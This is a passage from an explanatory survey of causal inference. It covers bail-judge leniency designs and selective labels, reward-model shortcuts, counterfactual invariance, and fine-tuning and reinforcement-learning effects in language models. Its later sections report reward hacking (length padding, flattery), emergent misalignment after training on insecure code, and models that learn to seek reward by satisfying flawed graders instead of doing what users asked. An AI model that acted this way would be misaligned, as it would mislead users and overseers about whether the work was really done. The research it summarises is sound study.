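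Differences in risk could explain some of this gap, and judges are supposed to consider risk. Arnold and colleagues therefore measure the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released, judged by whether they would miss a court date or be arrested again. This difference is a form of disparate impact, so it can exist without any intent to discriminate.

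Nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved, but the calculation needs only one unknown number for each race. This is the average risk μ, the share of all defendants of that race who would commit misconduct if released. Then

P(release | would not commit misconduct) = P(released and no misconduct) / (1 − μ)
P(release | would commit misconduct) = P(released and misconduct) / μ.

The court's records supply both numerators. With the researchers' main estimates of μ, the overall figures for New York give:

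| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Released and committed misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Estimated average risk μ | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Release rate, people who would not commit misconduct | 86.1% | 82.3% |
| Release rate, people who would commit misconduct | 59.0% | 53.0% |

The racial gap in release rates is 3.8 percentage points among people who would not commit misconduct and 6.0 points among those who would. About 61% of all defendants are in the first group and 39% in the second. Weighting the gaps by these shares gives 4.7 points, out of a raw gap of 7.2. Arnold and colleagues make the calculation judge by judge and adjust for court and time, which gives 4.2 points out of 6.8, or 62%. They estimate that 87% of judges release white defendants more often than Black defendants of equal risk.

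The 4.2-point estimate does not adjust for criminal history or type of charge, because these can be mediators. For example, heavier policing can lengthen a Black defendant's record. Adjusting for recorded characteristics lowers the estimate to 3.5 points.

Heavier policing can also affect the measure of risk, since misconduct includes new arrests. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge this and say their estimate isolates what bail judges add to existing disparities.

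### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Estimating μ is the difficult step. If some judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would equal μ, because random assignment makes them representative. No such judge exists, so Arnold and colleagues plot each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against the judge's release rate, separately by race. They then fit a line or curve through the points and use its value at a release rate of 100% as the estimate of μ.

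Suppose that judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants, and that 26%, 29% and 32% of those released commit misconduct. A straight line through these points gives a misconduct rate of 35% at full release. Under the most lenient judges, 28.8% of all defendants (0.9 × 32%) are released and commit misconduct. Anywhere from none to all of the remaining tenth could commit misconduct if released, so without the line, μ, the misconduct rate at full release, could be anything from 28.8% to 38.8%. Using the line means assuming that 62% of that last tenth would commit misconduct.

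A Wald ratio would answer a different question. Moving from the 70% judges to the 90% judges raises the share of defendants who are free and commit misconduct from 18.2% to 28.8%, and

(28.8% − 18.2%) / (90% − 70%) = 53%.

If the lenient judges release everyone the strict judges would release, this is the average risk of the people on whom they disagree. It exceeds 35% because judges release the safest people first. Chen and colleagues prove that a ratio of this kind gives the risk of everyone with a given record only if the judge's influence on release is uncorrelated with hidden risk among those people. They consider this assumption too strong, derive bounds for use when it fails, and train classifiers to do as well as possible in the worst case the bounds allow.

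The shape of the curve matters in New York:

| Extrapolation | μ, white | μ, Black | Gap in release due to disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points (79%) |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points (79%) |
| Local linear fit | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points (62%) |

Arnold and colleagues used the local linear fit as their main estimate because it is the most flexible, and it also gave the smallest effect. They tested the method on a quantity they could observe for everyone, the misconduct a model predicts from a defendant's record. They extrapolated its average from the released defendants and compared the result with the true average. The 95% interval included the true average for Black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants.

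The data show a positive effect even without extrapolation, which matters much more for the effect's size than for its direction. Bounds that use the outcomes at a release rate of 80% put the effect between 2 and 9 points, and bounds at 90% put it between 4 and 7 points. If white defendants' average risk is 34.6%, Black defendants' risk would have to be 51.6% for the effect to vanish. That 17-point gap is nearly twice the largest of the three estimates.

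### Correcting an algorithm's inputs

In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), the same researchers extend the method to risk scores. They consider linear scores, which multiply each input Xₖ, such as the number of prior convictions, by a weight βₖ and add up the results. Let Γₖ be the racial difference in input k among people with the same misconduct potential. The racial difference in scores among such people is then

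Δ = Σₖ Γₖβₖ.

For example, suppose that Black defendants have on average 0.5 more prior convictions than white defendants of equal misconduct potential, and that each conviction adds 4 points to the score. This input raises Black defendants' scores by an average of 2 points relative to comparable white defendants. Subtracting 0.5 from every Black defendant's count removes the difference. Correcting every input in this way makes Δ zero for any weights, and a new regression on the corrected inputs then sets the weights.

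Estimating Γₖ requires the average misconduct potential and its correlations with race and each input. Extrapolating across judges, as before, provides estimates of these quantities. In New York, a conventional algorithm scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than white defendants of equal misconduct potential. The corrected algorithm removed this gap and lowered the mean squared error by 12.1%.

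Fairness constraints usually reduce accuracy, but here accuracy improved because the new algorithm corrects for the conventional one's having learned only from released defendants. The improvement is an estimate that depends on the extrapolation, since nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. The method also leaves a legal problem unresolved, because adjusting inputs explicitly by race could expose a court to a disparate treatment claim, while leaving them unadjusted could expose it to a disparate impact claim.

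### Checking the assumptions

Random assignment is partly testable. New York judges work shifts on a rotating calendar, and soon after arrest, defendants appear before whichever judge is on duty. Arnold and colleagues checked whether defendant and case characteristics predict the judge's leniency. A joint test gave a p-value of 0.300 for white defendants and 0.101 for Black defendants. Neither result is significant at the usual levels, although the second is close to the 10% threshold, and the test covers only characteristics that the court recorded.

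Exclusion requires that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whom to release. Chen and colleagues treat this as automatic, because the recorded outcome depends only on the release decision and the defendant's true label. This assumes that a defendant has the same true label whichever judge releases them. A judge who explains the court date more clearly, or sets a higher bail, might change what the defendant does. Arnold and colleagues call exclusion "fundamentally untestable" but consider it reasonable, because bail judges make only one decision in a case and misconduct follows soon after. They also cite two studies in a similar setting that found no separate effect of the bail amount.

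Monotonicity means that a more lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would release. It rules out defiers, and it fails if judges differ in skill or in what worries them. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with three judges who decide liability for negligence. Each hears 600 cases against negligent people and 400 against diligent ones.

| | Negligent people held liable | Diligent people held liable | All people held liable |
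|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 95% | 5% | 59% |
| Judge 2 | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| Judge 3 | 55% | 45% | 51% |

Judge 1 is the strictest overall but the most lenient towards diligent people. In the example, a wrongful finding of liability raises a diligent person's chance of later negligence from 10% to 20%. Suppose, to complete the calculation, that liability has no effect on people who were negligent. Judge 1 holds 20 diligent people liable, which leads to 2 extra cases of later negligence, while judge 3 holds 180 liable, which leads to 18. The Wald ratio for these two judges is

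(2 − 18) / (590 − 510) = −0.2.

Liability seems to reduce later negligence by 20 points, although it doesn't reduce anyone's negligence. Researchers can look for such reversals by checking whether judges who are lenient overall are also lenient towards each recorded type of defendant. They cannot run this check for types the data do not distinguish, such as negligent and diligent people in this example.

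Contraction does not need monotonicity, because it compares total misconduct in two similar pools. Arnold and colleagues do not need it either, but their extrapolation needs judges' skill to vary with leniency in a simple way. In one model they describe, a judge with release rate κ and skill λ sees a misconduct rate among released defendants of

μ + ½λ(κ − 1).

A skill of zero means the judge releases people at random. If average skill is the same at every level of leniency, the points lie around a straight line that reaches μ at κ = 1. The invented judges with rates of 26%, 29% and 32% all have λ = 0.6. If those who release 90% chose at random instead, their misconduct rate would be 35%, and a line through the points for the 70% and 90% judges would reach 39.5% at κ = 1, 4.5 points too high. A quadratic curve can correct for skill that changes steadily with leniency, but fitting a curve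 can't rule out a sudden change among judges more lenient than any in the data.

### Doing without an instrument

Many banks and hospitals have no random assignment to exploit. They can instead assume selection on observables, meaning that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk whether or not anyone saw their outcome. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) evaluates models under this assumption with a doubly robust estimator, which combines a model of the outcome with a model of who receives a label and is consistent if either model is correct. The estimator does not correct for decisions based on private information. In the example of the steady home, it would assign the released defendants' rates to everyone, giving 33% for group A and 20% for group B when the true rate is 40% for both.

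De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) instead use agreement between decision-makers. According to Chen and colleagues, this approach fills in a bad outcome for cases that different decision-makers consistently reject. If every judge jailed the 500 people in group B without a steady home, the approach would count them all as certain to commit misconduct and put group B's risk at 60%.

Bounds avoid guessing how jailed people would have behaved if released. Of 1,000 people in group A, judges jailed 250, and 250 of those released committed misconduct, so the group's true rate is between 25% and 50%. Of 1,000 in group B, judges jailed 500, and 100 of those released committed misconduct, so the true rate is between 10% and 60%. Group A's rate could be anywhere from 35 points below group B's to 40 points above it, so an auditor could not tell which group is riskier.

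Several papers from 2026 try to make such ranges useful. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the frontier, meaning the best combinations of fairness and accuracy that any algorithm could achieve. When decision-makers see information that is missing from the data, the paper identifies the frontier only partially, and only for particular loss functions. To identify a single frontier, it assumes that labels are missing at random given the recorded characteristics and that everyone has some chance of receiving a label. The second assumption also fails in group B if the analyst adds housing to the data, because the judge released nobody without a steady home.

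*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on how much worse a model could perform in the full population than among the selected patients. The estimates improve as researchers record more of the variables that drove selection, although the method performed well in tests with only one of them. A hospital using it therefore has to know something about how patients entered its data.

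*Hidden Tails* (2026) derives the range of possible values for a model's average loss in its worst cases, which matters to a lender more concerned with large losses than with typical ones. It also ranks the missing outcomes by how much observing each one would narrow that range per unit of cost. A bank could use this ranking to choose some normally refused loans to approve, but a court has much less freedom to release people to get better data.

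## Causal methods for language models and reward models

Most causal methods for text start with one attribute, such as length or the name of the person mentioned, and test whether changing it changes the model's output. They do this because text, unlike a hospital record, isn't already divided into variables whose causal roles experts can debate. A causal graph for a chatbot's answer would need nodes for topic, tone, accuracy and everything else that a reader might notice.

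### Reward models and their shortcuts

A reward model is a network that gives a score to an answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where somebody has marked the answer they prefer. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training looks for scores that make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. The developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

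*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the shortcuts that reward models learn. If the preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, the reward model may score long answers higher regardless of quality. If annotators like to be flattered, it may reward agreement over truth. More data of the same kind would contain the same patterns.

These correlations are spurious, like the one between cows and grass in photographs, but here the developers cause the distribution shift themselves. Length may be a fair guide to quality among answers that weren't written to raise the reward model's score. Once a language model is trained to raise that score, it can pad its answers until length no longer indicates quality. Researchers call this reward hacking.

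### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define what it would mean for a model to ignore an attribute Z of a text X. Let X(z) be the text we would have seen if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that a predictor f gives the same output whichever value Z takes:

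f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

A reward model that is invariant to length gives the long and short versions of an answer the same score. The definition does not require a list of the text's other attributes. Veitch and colleagues divide a text into only three parts: one that Z does not affect, one that does not affect the label, and one that Z affects and that affects the label. An invariant predictor can use only the part that Z does not affect.

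Requiring invariance can be too strict. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a more detailed review, which readers find more helpful because of the detail. A predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore this detail, even if it would improve predictions in every setting. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor also has the best worst-case performance, but only under further conditions, chiefly that the link between Z and the label is purely spurious.

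### The direction of causation decides the penalty

Most texts have no observed counterfactual version, so training has to enforce a property that can be measured without one. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical properties that every counterfactually invariant predictor must have. These properties depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text, a distinction that also matters for invariant risk minimisation.

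Take film reviews, where Y is the reviewer's star rating and Z is the genre. The label comes first, because people write the text to explain their rating. Suppose that 80% of reviews of romantic comedies are positive, compared with 40% of reviews of horror films. A predictor that reads every reviewer's opinion perfectly and ignores genre will call 80% of one group positive and 40% of the other. Its output depends on genre overall, but not among reviews with the same rating. The right signature is therefore

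f(X) independent of Z, given Y.

Now let Y be whether readers vote a product review helpful, and let Z be its sentiment. Here the text causes the label. Suppose that half of all reviews are well written, whatever their sentiment, but that book reviews are positive and get generous votes, while clothing reviews are negative and get few. Readers call 90% of the well-written book reviews helpful and 50% of the others. For clothing, the figures are 50% and 10%. A predictor that scores only the quality of the writing gives the same scores to positive and negative reviews overall. Among reviews voted helpful, however, 64% of the positive ones are well written, compared with 83% of the negative ones. The vote is a collider, like the visit to the clinic, and conditioning on it creates a dependence. With this kind of confounding the right signature is

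f(X) independent of Z,

without conditioning on Y. If the text causes the label but the correlation arose from how someone selected the data, and is purely spurious, the conditional version applies again.

Either signature can be used as a training penalty. Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are by the largest difference between their averages of any function in a chosen class. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on Amazon clothing reviews in which they had altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a spurious signal. The label was the review's score, so the conditional penalty was the right one. With it, reversing the signal changed the predicted label in 1.4% of reviews. With the other penalty, that rate was never below 2.8%, and making the penalty strong enough to work well reduced accuracy much more. In a test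 that swapped positive and negative adjectives in real reviews, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps than it was with no penalty.

A predictor can have the signature without being invariant. For example, it could raise the scores of half the texts when Z changes and lower the other half by the same amount, leaving the distribution of scores unchanged. Choosing the signature also requires knowing the direction of causation and, when the text causes the label, whether confounding or selection produced the correlation. An analyst usually knows whether the text or the label came first, but telling confounding from selection is harder.

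### Penalising known shortcuts

Wang and colleagues apply this idea to reward models. For length, they sort answers into bins and add a penalty for every pair of bins whose scores have different distributions:

preference loss + λ Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′).

Ten bins give 45 pairs to compare. The penalty enforces unconditional independence, which seems right because annotators read an answer before they judge it. Wang and colleagues also try a conditional variant that compares preferred answers only with each other, and rejected answers only with each other. They report that their approach reduces biases towards length, flattery, irrelevant concepts and demographic groups.

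Their test for flattery shows why the choice between the variants matters. Each prompt contains a question and an answer that the user hesitantly suggests. The researchers add "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred response with a probability of 80%, and otherwise to the start of the rejected one. A reward model whose scores were based only on this phrase would pick the preferred response 80% of the time.

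A perfect reward model would give 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one. Of the responses with the phrase, 80% would score 1, compared with 20% of those without it. Training with the unconditional penalty would therefore move the model away from these correct scores, while the conditional penalty would be zero. This happens because the researchers added the phrase after deciding which response was better, so the label causes the attribute in this data set. The unconditional penalty may suit ordinary preference data better, so a developer who tunes the method on an artificial test like this one could choose the wrong penalty for real use.

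If hard questions attract answers that are both longer and better, accurate scores should differ between the length bins, and forcing the score distributions to match would remove real differences in quality. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their signatures, which assume that the part of the text unaffected by Z is also statistically independent of Z.

### Rewriting the answers

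A developer who penalises length and flattery may miss a third shortcut that nobody has noticed. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, approach the problem from the other side. Their method, Crome, asks a language model to list the attributes that ought to determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and needs no list of shortcuts. It then adds two kinds of synthetic pairs to the training data:

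- A language model rewrites an answer to make one of the listed attributes better or worse. The label prefers the better version.
- The method places two answers under an unrelated question, where neither is of any use. The label is a tie, so the reward model should give each an even chance of being preferred.

Crome keeps the synthetic pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain, and trains on them along with the original data. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher, it improved average accuracy by up to 5.4% over the baselines. The largest gains were 13.2% in safety and 7.2% in reasoning. Srivastava and colleagues also had the reward model pick the best of N answers. This test gets harder as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer with a rare feature that the reward model wrongly scores highly.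 Crome's advantage persisted as N increased.

Crome includes the tied pairs because the rewrites are imperfect. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the upgraded pairs alone could teach the reward model that longer is better. The tied pairs put the same two answers under an irrelevant question and label them a tie, so a rule that always rewards length no longer fits the data. But if every upgrade happened to be longer, a rule that rewards length only in relevant answers would still fit both kinds of synthetic pair. Ruling it out would require examples in which the better answer is shorter. Crome also depends on the language model's list of attributes. If the list omits honesty about uncertainty, for example, no rewrite will teach the reward model to value it.

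RATE, a 2024 method by Reber and colleagues, measures how much an attribute affects a reward model's score, and deals with imperfect rewrites by rewriting twice. Suppose a formal tone adds 1 point to the score, and a language model also fixes typos whenever it rewrites an answer, which adds 0.5. A formal answer with typos scores 3. Its informal rewrite loses 1 point for tone and gains 0.5 for the fixed typos, so it scores 2.5, and comparing the two directly gives an effect of only 0.5 for formality. RATE has the language model rewrite the informal version back into a formal one, which scores 3.5 because the typos are already gone. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 1.

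Side effects cancel only if both rewrites share them. If the second rewrite polished the text further and added another 0.5, the estimate would be 1.5. If formal versions were always wordier than informal ones, the estimate would include the effect of the extra words, however many times the text was rewritten. The method therefore needs an assumption similar to the exclusion restriction for an instrument, namely that the instruction to change the tone affects the score only through tone. With text, people can at least read a sample of the rewrites to see what else changed.

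### Swapping names

Names are among the few attributes that a program can change without altering the rest of a text. An auditor can give a language model the same résumé or request for advice under two names and compare the outputs. This is a correspondence experiment with a model in place of the employer, and it tests counterfactual invariance directly because the auditor sees both versions. Veitch and colleagues point out that when Z is a protected attribute, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness.

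Equal average outcomes can hide individual decisions that change with an applicant's name. Suppose a model screens 1,000 résumés, first under a man's name and then under a woman's. It accepts 30 applicants only under the man's name and another 30 only under the woman's. The acceptance rates are equal, but the decision changed for 6% of applicants. Some of these changes may be noise, since many language models give varying answers to identical prompts. An auditor should therefore also run each résumé twice under the same name. If 5% of decisions change anyway, the name accounts for very little of the 6%. Repeated runs reduce this noise but cannot show whether the model responded to sex or to something else about a particular name. Separating the two requires testing many names for each group.

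An auditor who cannot edit the texts can use the signatures derived by Veitch and colleagues as a weaker check. Under their assumptions, a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if the text causes the label and the two are confounded. If the label causes the text, as when doctors write notes to describe a diagnosis, the predictor satisfies equalized odds, meaning its predictions are independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true label. The choice between these two popular fairness measures then depends partly on how the data arose, though Veitch and colleagues leave open whether anyone ought to choose a measure on that basis.

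### What fine-tuning teaches by accident

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller data set, often for one task. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat the way someone assembled the data set as a confounder:

task ← curation → persona.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on code with hidden security flaws and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The code had come from a model instructed to hide its flaws, so every example combined the coding task with the manner of a malicious author. When they presented the same insecure code as teaching material, the misalignment did not appear. This control is good causal evidence because it changed the framing but not the code.

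Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, GRASP, tries to remove the persona without anyone having to describe it. It first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and finds, for each weight matrix it trained, the single direction that accounts for most of the change. It then discards this model and fine-tunes again from the start, subtracting from every gradient its component along that direction. Whatever the original model already had along the direction stays in place. This works under three assumptions:

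- The persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example.
- The task is varied, so its push is spread over many directions.
- The persona's push is the larger one, because the original model did not expect the persona to accompany the task.

If the task's average push is spread evenly over 100 directions, blocking one removes at most a tenth of its size. If the task is narrow, the main direction may be the task itself, and GRASP would then block what the developer wanted to teach. The researchers suggest inspecting the direction before removing it, and chose data sets for which the assumptions were plausible.

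After ordinary fine-tuning on the insecure code, a 32-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to 59.1% of general questions, or 4.0% excluding incoherent answers. GRASP reduced both figures to zero, and the model still wrote insecure code in 92.3% of test cases, compared with 93.9% without GRASP. In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP cut misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%.

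The third test used financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning posts. Fine-tuning made the model lean further right on topics such as immigration and gun control.

| | Right-leaning answers | Quality of financial advice (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.6% | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.3% | 0.77 |
| GRASP | 39.7% | 0.99 |

GRASP removed more than half of the drift. It also led to better advice than ordinary fine-tuning did, an improvement that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues stress, but both versions gave worse advice than the model did before fine-tuning. On these measures, a developer would have done best not to fine-tune the model.

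### Spurious correlations in an agent's memory

Agents are language models that act over many steps, and many store notes on past tasks to consult later. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) studies the spurious correlations that these notes can contain. In one example, when a household agent has to heat something, it retrieves old notes that mention a microwave, and the right action is to go to the microwave. The type of task determines both which notes it retrieves and which action is right. The agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever its notes mention one, and it then stores that action as another such note.

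The researchers built a benchmark from four existing data sets and measured how often agents relied on spurious patterns of three types. These are the results for household tasks with the model Qwen3.6-27B:

| Memory system | Tasks solved | Recorded common cause | Unrecorded common cause | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
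| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

Every memory system solved more tasks but also relied far more on spurious patterns. According to the paper, this is because the systems retrieve notes by association, so a system that is good at finding relevant notes is also good at finding misleading ones.

The column for unrecorded common causes needs some caution. To find spurious patterns, the researchers drew a causal graph from the order of events and the recorded actions, then looked for correlated variables with no path from one to the other. If such a pair also had no recorded common cause, they attributed the correlation to a hidden one. But the correlation could also come from a real effect missing from the logs, and tests on the recorded variables cannot reliably tell the two apart.

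The paper's remedy, CAMEL, removes from each stored note's representation the component it shares with other notes from the same context. When the agent searches its memory, CAMEL slightly changes the representations along directions it treats as non-causal and demotes notes whose ranking depends on those directions. The paper reports less reliance on all three types of pattern, with equal or better performance on ordinary tasks. The method assumes that what notes from the same context share is spurious. This assumption fails in a kitchen where the microwave is the only way to heat food, because the agent needs to remember that shared information.

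### What varied training selects

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, including habits that did nothing to earn it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

change in how common a trait is = Cov(w, z) / E[w],

where z is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for others, and w is the relative factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability. Suppose that half of a model's answers are correct, and that 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones end with a cheerful remark. If one round of training doubles the weight of correct answers, the share with a cheerful remark rises from 50% to 53.3%, though no reward depended on it. In the paper's simulations, traits that were positively correlated with quality spread in this way and negatively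 correlated ones declined.

Varying the training environments should weaken such habits, because a remark that goes with correct answers in one kind of task may go with wrong ones in another. Invariant risk minimisation is based on the same idea. However, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward. A model that seeks reward works out what the grader will score highly and does that, even if the developers intended something else.

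An invented example shows why variety has this effect. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either by a trick that works only there or by seeking reward, which works everywhere. At first, each trick is 10,000 times as likely as seeking reward. Training has 1,000 updates, and each successful update raises a strategy's weight by 1%.

| Environments | Updates that strengthen each trick | Updates that strengthen reward-seeking | Final share of reward-seeking |
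|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 44% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 65% |

The example assumes that what the model learns about seeking reward in one environment carries over fully to the others. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis of a toy model, similarly concluded that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The two models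 were trained differently, so this does not refute the o3 result, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect.

Variety in environments does not by itself favour reward-seeking over doing what the user asked, because both strategies work across environments. Their rewards can differ when graders make mistakes. If a grader accepts code that passes its tests without solving the problem, a reward-seeking model can earn reward for such code, while an honest model may earn none. Across many environments with different grader flaws, the relation between honest work and reward varies, but the relation between satisfying the grader and reward stays the same. A method that keeps only stable relations would therefore favour satisfying the grader over doing what the user asked.

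## Which assumptions can be checked

Every causal method combines data with assumptions about how the data arose. Data can confirm some of these assumptions to a useful degree. They can refute others but never confirm them, because data can match every testable implication of a false assumption. Some assumptions have no testable implications at all.

| | Example from robustness | Example from fairness |
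|---|---|---|
| Data can confirm it | An instrument changes the feature of interest | Both men and women apply to every department |
| Data can only refute it | The instrument affects the outcome only through that feature | Courts assign defendants to judges at random |
| Data cannot touch it | A relation will also hold in an environment nobody has sampled | How a person's score relates to the score they would have had as a member of another group |

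Whether an assumption can be checked depends on the data available. Hospital records alone cannot rule out a hidden confounder between a drug and recovery, but a trial that assigns the drug at random can remove it. No experiment helps determine the unknown correlation in Silva's fairness example.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) sorts questions into three layers: seeing, P(y | x); doing, P(y | do(x)); and imagining. Imagining covers counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it.

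The causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost any structural causal model, the answers at one layer do not determine the answers at the next. A model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between the observational and interventional layers. For any model, another one produces the same observational data but responds differently to some intervention.

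Two of their models show the gap between doing and imagining. In both, one fair coin decides whether a patient gets a treatment, and a second coin U decides how the patient responds:

In Model A, the patient survives if U = 1, with or without treatment. In Model B, a treated patient survives if U = 1, and an untreated patient survives if U = 0.

Suppose a treatment does nothing in model A, while in model B it saves half the patients and kills the other half. Both models put a quarter of patients in each combination of treatment and survival. In a randomised trial, half of each arm would survive under either model, so we could not find out which is true by running a larger trial. Yet the models disagree about a patient who received the treatment and died. In model A this patient would have died anyway, while in model B the patient would have survived without treatment.

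Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, give a similar example. Someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing tails is no better a policy than guessing heads, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero, but this time tails would have won you $10,000.

Counterfactual fairness belongs to the counterfactual, or "imagining", layer of Pearl's causal hierarchy. Running a screening program on the same résumé under two names shows only how the program responds to the name, not what the résumé would have contained if the applicant's race had been different.

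Experiments can still narrow the range of possible answers to a counterfactual question. Suppose that in another trial 90% of untreated patients survive, compared with 40% of treated ones. Of every 100 people, 60 would die if treated and only 10 would die if untreated, so at least 50 of those 60 would survive without treatment. A treated patient who died therefore had at least an 83% chance of surviving untreated.

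Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference remains possible under the theorem, but that data from a lower layer must be supplemented with assumptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) distinguishes assumptions based on expert knowledge from those defended as excluding only a negligible share of possible models. The assumption that two effects do not exactly cancel is of the second kind.

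### Testing conditional independence

Many checks on causal assumptions, including the one in invariant causal prediction, are tests of conditional independence. If the conditioning variable takes only a few values, the analyst can simply test for independence within each value. This makes equalized odds fairly easy to check when the true label is yes or no.

Conditional independence is much harder to test when the conditioning variables are continuous. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), Shah and Peters proved that if a test wrongly rejects conditional independence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution, then it detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time. Such a test is no more useful than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

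*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show why conditional independence is hard to test. Let C be a continuous variable and D the digit in its thirtieth decimal place. Let A and B each equal D plus independent noise of variance 1. A and B have a correlation of about 0.89, and anyone using an ordinary analysis would conclude that C does not explain it. But C determines D, so A and B are independent given C. For every real conditional dependence, there is a conditionally independent distribution of this kind that the test cannot distinguish from it.

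He and colleagues attribute the test failures seen in practice to estimation errors, rather than to causes hidden in the thirtieth decimal place, which nobody expects in real data. Many tests predict A from C and B from C, then check whether the prediction errors are correlated. If analysts knew the exact distribution of A and of B at each value of C, they could build a valid test that would detect any dependence given enough data. In practice they have to estimate these relations, and errors in the two estimates can make A and B appear dependent given C when they are not.

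Suppose A and B are independent given C, but the predictions of A and B from C both miss a little of C's influence, so each residual contains an extra 0.1 × C. If C and the noise have variance 1, the residuals have a covariance of 0.01. With 1,000 observations, the standard error is about 0.03, and the test will rarely detect this covariance. With a million, the standard error is 0.001, and the test will almost certainly reject independence even though it holds. Collecting more test data therefore makes false rejections more likely unless the predictions also improve.

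In one of He and colleagues' simulations, the false-positive rate was 21% when the predictions and the possible dependence involved the same part of C and 10% when they involved different parts, compared with the usual target of 5%. Tests can also miss real dependence. If A and B are positively correlated when C is positive and negatively correlated when it is negative, their average covariance can be zero. Testing within smaller ranges of C can detect this pattern, but maximizing the test's sensitivity also makes it more likely to respond to prediction errors.

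Better prediction models should help here, as they do when estimating effects. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, tested TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. In their harder synthetic setting, with 5,000 observations, its treatment-effect estimates had a bias below 2%, compared with 8% to 10% for three ensembles of conventional models. However, the simulations had no hidden confounders, and a better prediction model would not detect them.

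### From known environments to new ones

Suppose that a relation has held in m environments, drawn at random from a large population of environments, and that a fraction q of that population violates it. The chance of seeing no violation in the sample is (1 − q)ᵐ. This chance is at least 5% as long as

q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

Colored MNIST's training data has two environments, and with two, up to 78% of the population could violate the relation. The limit falls to 28% with nine environments and 14% with 20. These figures assume that the analyst can tell without error whether the relation holds in each environment, which is optimistic given the problems with independence tests.

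They also assume that the next environment comes from the same population as the others. This assumption fails if a hospital adopts a new prescribing policy next year, and data from past hospitals can't rule out such a change, however many hospitals there are, if none of them made it. Someone who knows how doctors prescribe may have good reason, from outside the data, to expect a relation to hold anyway.

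### Partial checks

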